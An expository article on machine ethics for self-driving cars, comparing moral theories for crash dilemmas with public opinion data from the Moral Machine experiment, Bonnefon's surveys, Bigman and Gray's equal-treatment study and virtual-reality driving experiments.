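# Adjusting ethical theories so that machine decisions are socially acceptable

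## Machine decisions, moral theories and public acceptance

Machine ethics, a field between philosophy and computer science, studies how machines should act when their decisions affect people. Much of the work concerns automated vehicles, which drive themselves without a human ready to take over. Such a vehicle can end up in a crash dilemma, where every available manoeuvre harms or endangers someone. Moral philosophy offers several theories for choosing among the manoeuvres, and researchers have also asked the public which one the vehicle should choose. The answers often differ. Most people reject some choices that follow from a respected theory and favour others that follow from no theory. Some researchers now try to narrow this gap by adjusting the theories, or the decision rules that engineers derive from them.

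### Why the choice comes before the crash

A human driver whose brakes fail has perhaps a second to react, and few people would call the resulting swerve a moral decision. An automated vehicle has little more time, but its software picks a manoeuvre according to priorities that its makers set long before. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, give the example of a woman who pushes a stroller into the vehicle's path when it is too late to brake. The vehicle can go straight on and endanger mother and child, or swerve and endanger another pedestrian or its own occupants. The programmers can influence the outcome only through what they wrote earlier, which has to include a way to distinguish backpacks, dogs and humans, and a value for each.

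A vehicle whose software ignores the question of who should bear the danger still has a policy on it. If it always brakes hard in its lane, the danger falls on whoever is in the lane. A vehicle also cannot realistically work out the answer on the spot. *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (Kuipers, 2018) describes how specialists carry out a proper decision analysis in medicine. They list the possible outcomes, search the literature for their probabilities, interview the patient about how much each outcome matters, and then test how far the result depends on shaky estimates. A vehicle can do the arithmetic in milliseconds but cannot interview the people at risk. Kuipers thinks such an analysis may still be useful afterwards, to check whether a quick decision was right.

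Owners could in principle choose their cars' settings themselves. Savulescu and colleagues argue against this because they expect owners to program their cars to save people like themselves or, more likely still, their own families. Each setting would serve its owner, but everyone would end up worse off. That leaves the choice to manufacturers and regulators.

Driverless cars are already in traffic. Alphabet's Waymo had brought its driverless ride-hailing service to 14 US cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in late October it was expanding its service areas in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, operates entirely without drivers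 in mainland China and sells driverless rides in Dubai. *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* (Lucia, 2026) also lists testing or expansion in London, Switzerland, Hong Kong, Abu Dhabi and South Korea. Europe is further behind. In June 2026, trials there were still some months away, according to *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (Digital Journal, 2026).

These services may well make roads safer overall. Waymo compared its vehicles with human drivers over the two years to June 2026 and estimated that its vehicles had 841 fewer crashes with injuries. Herger (2026), in *Why We’re Developing Self-Driving Cars—and Often Forget the Reasons*, complains that nobody takes this figure seriously. But this total does not show who suffers the remaining harm.

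### The trolley problem and four moral theories

Most discussions of crash dilemmas start from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A trolley will kill one group of people unless someone diverts it toward a second group. In the classic version, five people are on the main track and one is on the sidetrack. The case is useful for studying intuitions about sacrificing some people to spare others, because experimenters can vary the number and kind of people on each track. Savulescu and colleagues respond to critics who call the case far-fetched by arguing that automated vehicles will meet situations that closely resemble it. Their stroller example partly supports this, but two differences remain. The person at the switch knows who will die, whereas a vehicle's software must rely on probabilities. That person also decides only once, while a programmed priority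 applies to every vehicle in the fleet whenever that kind of crash occurs.

Utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total welfare, counting everyone's happiness and pain equally. It is a form of consequentialism, the family of theories on which only consequences make an action right or wrong. A utilitarian diverts the trolley because one death is less bad than five. The theory suits computers, since software can multiply the probability of each outcome by its value and add up the results. Kuipers explains that the difficulty is finding a short list of factors that captures what matters. The calculation can also favour morally repellent acts, because enough benefit to others will outweigh any harm to one person.

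Deontology grounds morality in duties, meaning obligations and prohibitions that can hold even when breaking them would do more good. Some deontologists think it is wrong to divert the trolley, often because whoever diverts it kills someone who was in no danger before. Rules are simple and easy to explain, and software can apply them efficiently. Kuipers objects that someone has to justify the rules in the first place, and that in practice they always have exceptions and unintended consequences. Most of Isaac Asimov's robot stories are about problems caused by his three laws of robotics.

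According to contractualism, an action is right if it fits principles that everyone affected could accept on fair terms. To make the terms fair, some contractualists imagine people choosing from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which of those affected they will turn out to be. What people would choose at the trolley switch then depends partly on their attitude to risk. Each has a five-in-six chance of being on the main track, so someone who considers only the odds would want the trolley diverted. Other contractualists do without the veil and compare the complaints that single individuals could bring against a principle, which gives less weight to the number of people affected.

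Virtue ethics starts from the character of the person who acts. People acquire virtues as a craftsman acquires skill, through experience and practice, and much of what they learn consists of concrete cases of good and bad conduct. For a vehicle, the natural question is what a careful and considerate driver would do. Much of the answer concerns the minutes before an emergency, when such a driver would, for example, slow down near a crossing. The theory suits machines that learn from examples better than machines that follow formulas, but it is of little help where no good example exists.

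There are other options. Savulescu and colleagues point out that a strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin at the switch, because that gives all six people the same chance of survival. Kuipers discusses utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, but not contractualism. He concludes that no single theory meets the demands on a robot, which must judge quickly in surroundings of unlimited complexity and improve with experience. He proposes a hybrid of fast reactions to familiar patterns, slower analysis of how those reactions turned out, and even slower learning. Such a hybrid might solve the problem of computation, but people would not necessarily accept its decisions.

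### Acceptance and acceptability

Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, distinguishes social acceptance from ethical acceptability, which people tend to conflate in debates about new technology. Social acceptance means that a community approves of a technology or merely tolerates it. Ethical acceptability depends on reflection about the moral issues that the technology raises. A decision is ethically acceptable if good moral reasons justify it, whether or not people approve. A survey can therefore measure social acceptance, but showing that a decision is ethically acceptable requires argument.

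Taebi, whose field is nuclear energy, gives an example of how acceptance can mean little. A company in Louisiana asked local communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility" without telling them that the plant would enrich uranium or giving them a quantitative estimate of the risks. It also consulted communities at some distance and left out those closest to the proposed sites. The communities it consulted did nominate sites, so the company had formally obtained acceptance. In other cases, the problem is why people accept a risk or how their acceptance is obtained. Compensation can work as a bribe, and people with little power may have no real chance to take part. Local surveys also miss some of those who will bear the risk, because they live in another country or are not yet born.

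Better consultation does not solve all of these problems. *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems*, a study of three projects that introduced recycled waste water for drinking, found that even an ideal public participation strategy was not enough to ensure ethical acceptability.

The same gap can arise with vehicles. Buyers may be content with a vehicle that protects its passengers however much it endangers others, but a survey of buyers would miss the pedestrians who bear the extra danger. Which public has to accept a technology is one of Taebi's six questions, and it is probably the most awkward one for vehicles, since almost everyone uses the road and does so in more than one role.

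Taebi is equally dissatisfied with ethics that leaves the public out. He argues that people exposed to a risk by others have a moral right to know about it and to consent to it. He concedes that individuals cannot have the veto that patients have in medicine, because society would come to a halt if anyone could veto any risk. He adds that a democracy should respect the variety of its citizens' values, and that the people exposed to a risk often know things about it that experts do not. In his view, their emotional reactions can be a source of moral insight and do not prove that they are irrational.

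A descriptive ethical framework explains how people make moral judgments, while a normative one sets out how they should. The Moral Machine experiment, which collected about 40 million answers to crash dilemmas online, provides data for descriptive frameworks. A descriptive framework fails if it predicts people's judgments wrongly. A normative framework can survive such a mismatch, because the people may be mistaken, but it fails if its principles contradict each other or if nobody can defend their implications. Going from a finding about what most people would do to an instruction for a vehicle therefore requires a normative premise, such as that widely shared judgments deserve weight.

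In practice, each kind of framework draws on the other. Taebi cites evidence that people's acceptance of energy technologies depends partly on whether they find the distribution of burdens and the procedure fair, so a description of what people accept already includes some of their moral opinions. Savulescu and colleagues observe that many ethical theories, arguably all, rely at some point on intuitions about cases, and that these intuitions have mostly come from a handful of philosophers. If intuitions count at all, there seems little reason to count only those of philosophers.

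### A running case

In an invented example of the conflict, an automated vehicle with one passenger is approaching a crossing when its brakes fail. Two pedestrians are crossing on red. The vehicle can stay in its lane, mount the pavement where one bystander is standing, or steer into a barrier. The table gives the chances of death for each manoeuvre, and anyone not listed for a manoeuvre is safe.

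| Manoeuvre | Who is in danger | Chance of death for each | Expected deaths | Passenger's chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | Two pedestrians | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Mount the pavement | One bystander | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hit the barrier | The passenger | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Expected deaths are the sum of each person's chance of dying, so staying in lane gives 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 expected deaths and the barrier gives 0.6. The simplest utilitarian rule for this case is to minimise expected deaths, which means choosing the barrier.

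Another rule minimises the highest risk that any single person faces. Risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, but the only harm here is death, so risks can be compared by probability alone. The highest individual probability of death is 0.5 in the lane, 0.8 on the pavement and 0.6 at the barrier. The rule therefore keeps the vehicle in its lane, and the fact that two people are there does not affect the result.

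A manufacturer might prefer to protect the passenger first and then minimise deaths. This rules out the barrier, the only manoeuvre that endangers the passenger. Of the other two, the pavement has fewer expected deaths (0.8 against 1.0), so the vehicle drives at the bystander.

Three defensible rules lead to three different manoeuvres from the same facts. Small changes in a rule's wording can also change the manoeuvre. A rule that minimises the chance that *anyone* dies sounds much like the utilitarian one, but its result depends on whether the pedestrians' fates are linked. If the impact would kill both pedestrians or neither, the chance of a death is 0.5 in the lane, and the vehicle stays there. If their fates are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the vehicle steers into the barrier. None of these rules depends on the red light, which many people would mention first.

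### Four responses to a conflict

Suppose the designers have adopted a rule that minimises expected deaths, so the vehicle hits the barrier. Suppose also that most respondents to a survey want the vehicle to stay in its lane, because the two pedestrians broke the law and the passenger did not. The designers can respond in four ways.

They can change the weights. If the death of someone crossing on red counts for only a fraction *w* of another death, staying in lane scores 1.0 × *w*, which beats the barrier when *w* is below 0.6. At *w* = 0.5, the score is 0.5 and the vehicle stays in its lane. This keeps the form of the theory and expresses the public's judgment as a number that anyone can dispute. Other considerations can still outweigh that judgment. With a third pedestrian in the lane, the score rises to 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the vehicle steers for the barrier again.

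Adding a constraint has a more rigid effect. The designers might forbid the vehicle to steer danger towards anyone who would be safe if it kept going. This rules out the pavement and the barrier before the vehicle compares how many people are at risk, so it must stay in the lane. It would do the same whether there were three pedestrians in the lane or thirty, and as the number rose, the respondents who asked for this outcome would presumably change their minds.

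Designers can also change what they evaluate. They might minimise the highest individual risk instead of the number of deaths, which again keeps the vehicle in its lane. Or they might assess the conduct that led to the danger, or a policy over millions of journeys instead of a single crash. Such a change is more fundamental than a new weight, and it can produce the public's answer for a different reason. For example, minimising the highest individual risk still keeps the vehicle in its lane when the pedestrians cross on green, even though the respondents' reason for that choice no longer applies.

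Finally, the designers can reject the judgment and keep the barrier. They might argue that a 0.5 chance of death is grossly disproportionate to crossing on red. Some judgments should be rejected however popular they are. Savulescu and colleagues give the example of a preference for saving members of one's own ethnic group. But anyone who rejects a judgment needs a reason that doesn't depend on the disputed theory, since otherwise no judgment could count against that theory. Savulescu and colleagues look for such reasons through reflective equilibrium, a method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together.

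## Measuring what people accept in crash dilemmas

Adjusting a theory to public judgments requires measuring those judgments. Researchers usually describe a crash dilemma in words or pictures and ask people what the vehicle should do. Much of the debate about public opinion draws on a set of six American surveys from 2015 and the far larger Moral Machine experiment. Both used hypothetical crashes in which the deaths were certain, so neither measured attitudes to risk.

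### Approving of one vehicle and buying another

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reported six online surveys with 1,928 participants in total. All participants lived in the United States and earned 25 cents each through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Its workers are not necessarily representative of the US population.

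In the first survey, 182 people considered a vehicle that could either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its one passenger. Of these, 76% (95% confidence interval: 69% to 82%) thought sacrificing the passenger was more moral. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), their median rating of the most moral way to program such vehicles was 85. A smaller share, 67%, expected real vehicles to minimise casualties.

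In the second survey, with 451 people, the number of pedestrians varied from one to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger for a single pedestrian. Approval rose with the number of lives saved and was strong at five or more. A rule of minimising deaths gives no reason to prefer the passenger's life to a single pedestrian's, so most participants had some further reason to spare the passenger. It may have been loyalty to passengers or reluctance to make the vehicle swerve. The scenario cannot be used to distinguish the two, because the passenger dies only if the vehicle swerves.

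The third survey asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the vehicle, alone, with a co-worker or with a relative. In the version that *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) adapts for language models, "you and a family member" are driving over a bridge when 20 pedestrians appear ahead, and the only way to miss them is to plunge into the river. Even with a relative on board, participants' mean rating of the sacrifice was above the midpoint of the scale (confidence interval 54 to 66). But their median rating of how likely they were to buy the vehicle was 50 for one that protects its passengers and 19 for one that minimises casualties.

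The fourth survey (267 people) shows more precisely what participants objected to. They divided 100 points among different algorithms three times, according to how moral each was, how comfortable they were with it in other people's vehicles, and how likely they were to buy a vehicle that used it. An algorithm that kills its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use by others, but 33 for purchase. An algorithm that swerves into one pedestrian to save ten scored well on all three. So participants did not mind buying a vehicle programmed to save more lives, as long as it would not sacrifice them to do so.

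### Why this is a social dilemma

In a social dilemma, each person does better by making a certain choice whatever the others do, yet everyone does worse if they all make it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a protective vehicle lowers its owner's yearly risk by 1 unit but adds a total of 3 units to the risk of other road users. A buyer who cares only about their own safety will always choose it. If everyone buys one, each person's risk falls by 1 unit because of their own vehicle and rises by an average of 3 because of everyone else's, leaving them 2 units worse off. Someone can therefore praise casualty-minimising vehicles, hope that the neighbours buy them, and buy a protective one without contradiction. Savulescu and colleagues expected owners to behave like this if they could choose their own settings, and the surveys give that expectation some support.

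The usual remedy is a law that binds everyone, but participants disliked that too. The fifth survey (376 people) compared human drivers who could sacrifice themselves with algorithms that could sacrifice their passengers, in each case to save one or ten pedestrians. Participants considered the sacrifice moral, with a median rating of 70, but their agreement with enforcing it by law stayed below the midpoint in every scenario. Agreement was highest for an algorithm saving ten people, with a confidence interval of 33 to 46. In the sixth survey (393 people), the median likelihood of buying a vehicle was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it.

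Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that mandating casualty-minimising vehicles might increase deaths by delaying a safer technology. For example, if human drivers killed 1,000 people a year, protective automated vehicles 100, and casualty-minimising ones 90, the mandate would save 10 more lives a year than protective vehicles would. But if it delayed the whole changeover by one year, 900 more people would die, and the mandate would take 90 years to make up for those deaths.

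It is uncertain how much delay to expect. The purchase ratings were for a product people could not yet buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap may not persist. The sixth survey also compared regulation with no regulation, so the low figure may partly reflect dislike of government control. Where people hire driverless taxis instead of buying cars, the operator chooses one setting for the whole fleet. Passengers can refuse to ride, but they cannot choose a more protective vehicle for themselves while leaving less protective ones to their neighbours.

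### How the Moral Machine made its dilemmas

Bonnefon and colleagues varied only a few features of a crash at a time. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built a website to compare more of them, presenting crash dilemmas as a kind of game. In each dilemma, a vehicle's brakes have failed, and it can stay on course or swerve. Each option kills everyone in one group and spares everyone in the other. The user clicks on the preferred outcome for each of the 13 dilemmas in a session.

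The website drew the characters for each dilemma from a set of 20, including a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a homeless person, an executive, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Twelve of the 13 dilemmas tested species, number, age, gender, physical fitness or social status, with two dilemmas for each attribute. To test gender, for example, the website chose between one and five characters and placed their counterparts of the other sex on the opposite side, so that a female doctor faced a male doctor. To test number, it made two identical groups and added characters to one. The thirteenth dilemma was entirely random.

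Three further attributes varied at random in every dilemma: which group would die if the vehicle did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the vehicle, and whether there were crossing signals and who had a green light. According to the supplement by Awad and colleagues, the six main attributes allow 1,421,927 combinations, and the three others multiply this by 2 × 3 × 3 = 18, to give about 26 million possible dilemmas. The randomisation makes the answers useful because, for example, young groups were in the vehicle's path as often as elderly ones. If users spared the young more often, the groups' positions on the road cannot explain it.

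Between June 2016 and December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions. They had heard of the website and chose to visit it, and were not sampled to represent a population. Most of those who filled in an optional survey were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. To check how much this mattered in the United States, Awad and colleagues re-weighted respondents to match the census by age, gender, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same except for the choice between passengers and pedestrians. Re-weighting cannot correct for everything, because a woman of 60 who seeks out a website about crash dilemmas may not think like other women of 60.

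### From clicks to an average marginal component effect

The average marginal component effect is the average change in the probability of choosing an option when one of its features changes and the others vary at random. In the Moral Machine, choosing an option means sparing a group. The following answers are invented and cover 200 dilemmas in which the choice is between a young group and an elderly group of the same size.

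| Group in the vehicle's path | Dilemmas | Answers that spare the young | Answers that spare the elderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Elderly | 100 | 80 | 20 |

Comparing young and elderly groups in the same position shows the effect of age. Respondents spared 70% of the young groups in the vehicle's path but 20% of the elderly groups there, a difference of 0.50. Outside the path, they spared 80% of the young groups and 30% of the elderly groups, also a difference of 0.50. The effect is the average of these differences, 0.50.

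The same answers also give the effect of inaction. Respondents chose to stay on course, which kills the group in the vehicle's path, 30 times in the first row and 80 times in the second. That is 110 of 200 answers, or 0.55. The share for swerving is 0.45, so the effect of inaction is the difference, 0.10.

If a website shows some kinds of dilemma more often than others, a plain average is misleading. Suppose the first row had 300 dilemmas with the same proportions, so that 210 answers spared the young. Respondents would then have spared the young in 290 of 400 dilemmas, and the effect would seem to be 0.725 − 0.275 = 0.45. Giving both rows equal weight restores 0.50. Awad and colleagues had to make this kind of correction because their website showed dilemmas without crossing signals more often than dilemmas with them.

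The measure runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that the attribute makes no systematic difference (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*). Because the website always set younger against older groups when it tested age, the probabilities of sparing each group add up to 1. Adding 1 to the effect and dividing by 2 therefore gives the share of answers that spared the younger group. The actual effect of age was 0.49, so users spared the younger group in about 75% of these dilemmas.

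That figure does not measure how strongly anyone felt. An effect of 0.50 could mean that three quarters of people always save the young and one quarter always save the elderly, or that half always save the young and the rest pick at random. Readers also cannot infer from an effect of 0.49 how many elderly people a respondent would sacrifice for one child.

### The nine effects

The table lists the nine effects from strongest to weakest. Awad and colleagues state exact values for age and inaction but only plot the other seven as bars, so for those the table gives the limits that follow from their order.

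| Attribute | Outcome that users favoured | Average marginal component effect |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Sparing humans over pets | Above 0.49 |
| Number | Sparing more characters | Above 0.49 |
| Age | Sparing the young | 0.49 |
| Lawfulness | Sparing those who cross legally | Between 0.06 and 0.49 |
| Social status | Sparing those of higher status | Between 0.06 and 0.49 |
| Fitness | Sparing the fit | Between 0.06 and 0.49 |
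| Gender | Sparing women | Between 0.06 and 0.49 |
| Position | Sparing pedestrians over passengers | Between 0.06 and 0.49 |
| Intervention | Staying on course | 0.06 |

For the weakest effect, users chose to stay on course in about 53% of cases, which is close to indifference. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was the second weakest. It fits poorly with the second survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, in which only 23% approved of sacrificing a passenger for one pedestrian. One likely reason is that the passenger in that survey died only if the vehicle swerved, whereas the Moral Machine also included vehicles that would hit a barrier if they stayed on course. The preference for pedestrians was also the only effect that changed noticeably when Awad and colleagues re-weighted the American answers, so it is a poor basis for any rule.

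Some effects are narrower than their labels suggest. The researchers measured the effect of social status only by comparing homeless people with executives. They measured the effect of lawfulness only in dilemmas between pedestrians crossing legally and pedestrians crossing illegally, because a passenger cannot cross on red. The lawfulness effect therefore does not settle the running case from the previous section, in which the vehicle must choose between a passenger in a barrier crash and two pedestrians crossing on red.

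Awad and colleagues also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. Users were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl and 16 points less likely to spare a cat. They were less likely to spare a criminal than a dog, but more likely to spare a criminal than a cat. That ranking is hard to defend on any ethical theory, and it may partly result from the game-like format, with its cartoon figures.

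The researchers split the 492,921 people who completed the survey by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and every group leaned the same way on all nine attributes. Women, for example, favoured sparing women more strongly than men did, but men favoured it too. Later studies, such as *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), have used the effects of these nine attributes as a human standard for language models.

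### Three groups of countries

The strength of the preferences varied more between countries. Awad and colleagues computed the nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They then standardised each effect, expressing it as a distance from the average country, and used an algorithm to merge the countries with the most similar profiles step by step, which revealed three clusters.

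The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France, and some countries and territories with French influence. The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern cluster. Southern respondents also had a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker one for humans over pets. The preferences for pedestrians and for people who cross legally were about equally strong in all three clusters.

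*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists scores for four countries on three attributes, taken from the Moral Machine website.

| Preference | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Sparing the young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Sparing higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

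The website gives a score of 0 to the country with the weakest preference among 117, 1 to the country with the strongest, and values in between to the rest. These scores are not average marginal component effects. Japan's score of 0.00 means that Japanese respondents had the weakest preference for saving more people, but it does not imply that they were indifferent to numbers.

Several differences between countries correlate with known features of those countries. Respondents in individualistic cultures cared more about saving the larger number, and those in collectivist cultures, which emphasise respect for older people, favoured the young less. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. Where incomes were more unequal, respondents treated rich and poor characters more unequally. Awad and colleagues take such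 patterns as a sign that the answers are reliable despite the self-selected sample. That seems fair, since people clicking at random would not produce them. But the patterns cannot show that the average answer is accurate for any one country, because young male internet users in every country could differ from other people there in the same way.

### Offering equal treatment

Most Moral Machine dilemmas gave users no way to say that a vehicle should ignore age. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that this omission had made people appear to want unequal treatment. They recruited roughly representative samples of 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in Britain, and randomly assigned them to one of two versions of a questionnaire. One version forced a choice, such as whether vehicles should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse.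 The other added a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally.

When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women. When they could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did. Equal treatment was also the most common answer to every other question except whether to save more people or fewer. In the question about children and elderly people, about 80% chose it.

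Bigman and Gray regard their forced-choice results as a close match for the Moral Machine. The preferences run in the same direction, but the effect of gender is much larger in the forced-choice results. If 87.7% save women, the difference between the two probabilities is 0.877 − 0.123 = 0.75. That is well above even the Moral Machine's effect for age, and gender ranked only seventh there. People seem to give far more lopsided answers to a question that is only about gender than to a picture in which the lanes and signals also differ.

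In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option so that the vehicle decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). Lawfulness was the exception, as 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 993 Americans chose between two vehicles. One decided only by what Bigman and Gray call structural features, such as the number of people and whether the vehicle has to swerve, and the other also considered age, gender and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first. However, this was itself a forced choice between two fixed sets of criteria, so someone who wanted to protect children but found discrimination by status repugnant had to either give up that protection or accept the discrimination.

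*Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), by Awad and colleagues, concedes that Moral Machine users could not state a preference for equality, but points out that anyone who wanted vehicles to ignore age could have decided by another feature, such as the lane. If millions of people had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. Awad and colleagues also object to the wording of the first study. Two of the options contained the word "kill" but the third, equal treatment, did not, although a vehicle that treats children and elderly people equally still kills some of them. With the new wording in the second study, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

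Awad and colleagues then presented previously unpublished evidence. After a session, users could open a page with a slider for each of the nine attributes and set how much it should matter, with equality at the midpoint. At least one slider was moved by 585,531 users, more than 99% of those who saw the page. For species, number, age and lawfulness, the answers leaned clearly to one side and equality was not the most common setting. Equality was the most common setting for gender, fitness, the choice between passengers and pedestrians, and intervention. Social status was the only attribute on which the slider settings clearly differed from the choices users made in the dilemmas. Users had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas, but the most common setting on the slider was equality.

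Each slider could start at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the previous dilemmas. People tend to stay near a starting point, so this would bias the slider results toward their earlier choices. But the shift on social status shows that users were able to move away from the starting point.

The two sets of results conflict less than the exchange suggests. Both support equal treatment by gender, fitness and social status, and both support saving more people. Even on lawfulness, a small majority agreed with the Moral Machine's result once the question was reworded. The results do disagree about age, where most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment and most slider users did not. A vehicle that ignores age still has to hit someone, so it needs another rule, such as saving the most people or staying in its lane, and those rules can conflict.

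### Preferring an outcome and accepting it

When people must choose between two crash outcomes, their choice shows only which one they prefer. They may find both acceptable or both appalling. To find out, researchers need to have people rate each outcome separately.

The difference can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a vehicle can stay in its lane or hit a barrier, and three groups of respondents would give these options the following invented ratings, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

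| Share of respondents | Rating for the lane | Rating for the barrier | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | 5 | Lane |
| 20% | 3 | 2 | Lane |
| 40% | 1 | 6 | Barrier |

In a forced choice, 60% of people choose the lane. But if a rating of 5 or more counts as acceptance, only 40% accept the lane, while 80% accept the barrier. A manufacturer that followed the majority's choice would pick the option that most people find unacceptable. Social acceptance includes merely tolerating an option, so the ratings are the better guide for a regulator who wants to avoid a public outcry.

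Choices and ratings are nevertheless related. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann (2025) showed dilemmas from the Moral Machine to 34 German drivers aged 19 to 34 while recording their electrical brain activity. Participants first chose an outcome, then saw a decision they believed an artificial intelligence had made and rated it on the same seven-point scale. Each of 100 dilemmas appeared twice, once with a decision that matched the participant's own and once with the opposite.

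Participants rated matching decisions as much more acceptable than opposite ones. The average gap was 3.3 times its standard deviation across participants, so almost everyone probably showed it. Opposite decisions also produced stronger brain responses about 320 to 420 and 500 to 900 milliseconds after the decision appeared. Researchers associate these responses with stimuli that matter to a person, so the responses alone do not show moral disapproval.

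The result supports using a person's own choice as a rough guide to which decision they will find more acceptable. However, participants made their choice seconds before rating the vehicle's decision, and some may have rated the opposite decision lower to stay consistent. People who see a real crash in the news haven't made a choice beforehand. A decision may also be rated higher than the alternative and still be unacceptable.

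The experiment also served as a small replication of the Moral Machine. Bertheau and colleagues tested its two strongest and two weakest effects and confirmed three: the preferences for sparing more characters, humans over pets, and pedestrians over passengers. On the fourth, participants leaned slightly towards staying on course, but the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of 34 is too small to conclude much about an effect that was tiny among the Moral Machine's millions of participants. The researchers left out lawfulness because participants in a pilot test overlooked the traffic lights, and they did not test age, the most disputed attribute.

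Acceptance may also change once people see what a decision does. In the manuscript of their 2018 paper, Awad and colleagues note that they measured preferences before automated vehicles had faced such dilemmas on the road, and that opinions may shift when the victims are identifiable people. Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, simulated this change on a small scale in two experiments with 254 and 269 participants. Participants rated how permissible a decision was when they first viewed the scenario, and again after witnessing the outcome.

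## How answers change with the question and with who is driving

In their second experiment, Dong and colleagues described a car that had to run over two pedestrians or plunge off a cliff with its driver. Before learning what the driver would do, participants rated how permissible it was for him to make the decision, with an average of 4.03 out of 5. Once they learned that he had stayed on the road and killed the pedestrians, the average fell to 2.92. (The paper's text calls this change an increase, but its averages show a fall.) A survey that asked only one of these questions would have found either approval or mild disapproval, depending on which it asked. Designers who want to fit a rule to public judgment need to know how much of such a result comes from people's moral views and how much from the way researchers asked.

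### Reading about a crash and steering into one

Most surveys ask people to judge a crash from outside, with as much time as they like. *Goodness behind a wheel* (2026) argues that written dilemmas leave out cues that matter in real situations, and that small changes in wording can shift answers. Virtual reality avoids some of these problems by using a headset to place participants in a computer-generated street, where they see the pedestrians and have to steer.

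Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car. Obstacles came out of the fog in one or both lanes, and the participant chose a lane with the arrow keys. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, single people and groups. Participants had four seconds to choose in some trials and one second in others.

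The researchers then gave each obstacle a single number, its "value of life", to predict the choices. If two obstacles have the values *a* and *b*, and the car's starting lane makes no difference, the probability of sparing the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). In the four-second trials, a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, a difference of 0.64, so the predicted probability of sparing the boy over the man is 65.5%. The model predicted 91.6% of all choices correctly. A cruder model, with one value for all single humans and another for all animals, predicted 91.2%. The experiment therefore gives little support for fine distinctions between people, but it had only about six trials for each pair of obstacles, so it was a weak test of them.

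With one second to choose, the more detailed model's accuracy fell to 80.8%. Participants also hit the only obstacle in 12.0% of the trials with an empty lane, compared with 2.8% when they had four seconds. Nobody has a moral reason to do that, so these were slips. Someone who guesses will pick the wrong lane half the time, so guessing on about a quarter of all choices would produce a slip rate of about 12%.

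Driving errors can look like moral views when an experiment has no empty lane for comparison. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, including an experiment that gave 32 drivers two seconds to react in poor visibility. Only 62.5% managed to avoid five pedestrians when the other lane was empty, and 43% did so when it meant steering towards one pedestrian. The 43% figure therefore doesn't show that most people reject saving the greater number, since some of the other drivers may have tried to steer away and failed.

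Sütfeld and colleagues concluded from their results that engineers should model a vehicle's choices on those that people make in the same situation. Keeling (2017) objected to this approach in a commentary on the experiment. One difficulty is deciding which parts of the situation to copy. Software does not panic as a driver does, so what drivers do in one second is a poor guide to what it should do. Sütfeld and colleagues agree on this point, and treat the mistakes people make under time pressure as a reason to leave the choice to an algorithm.

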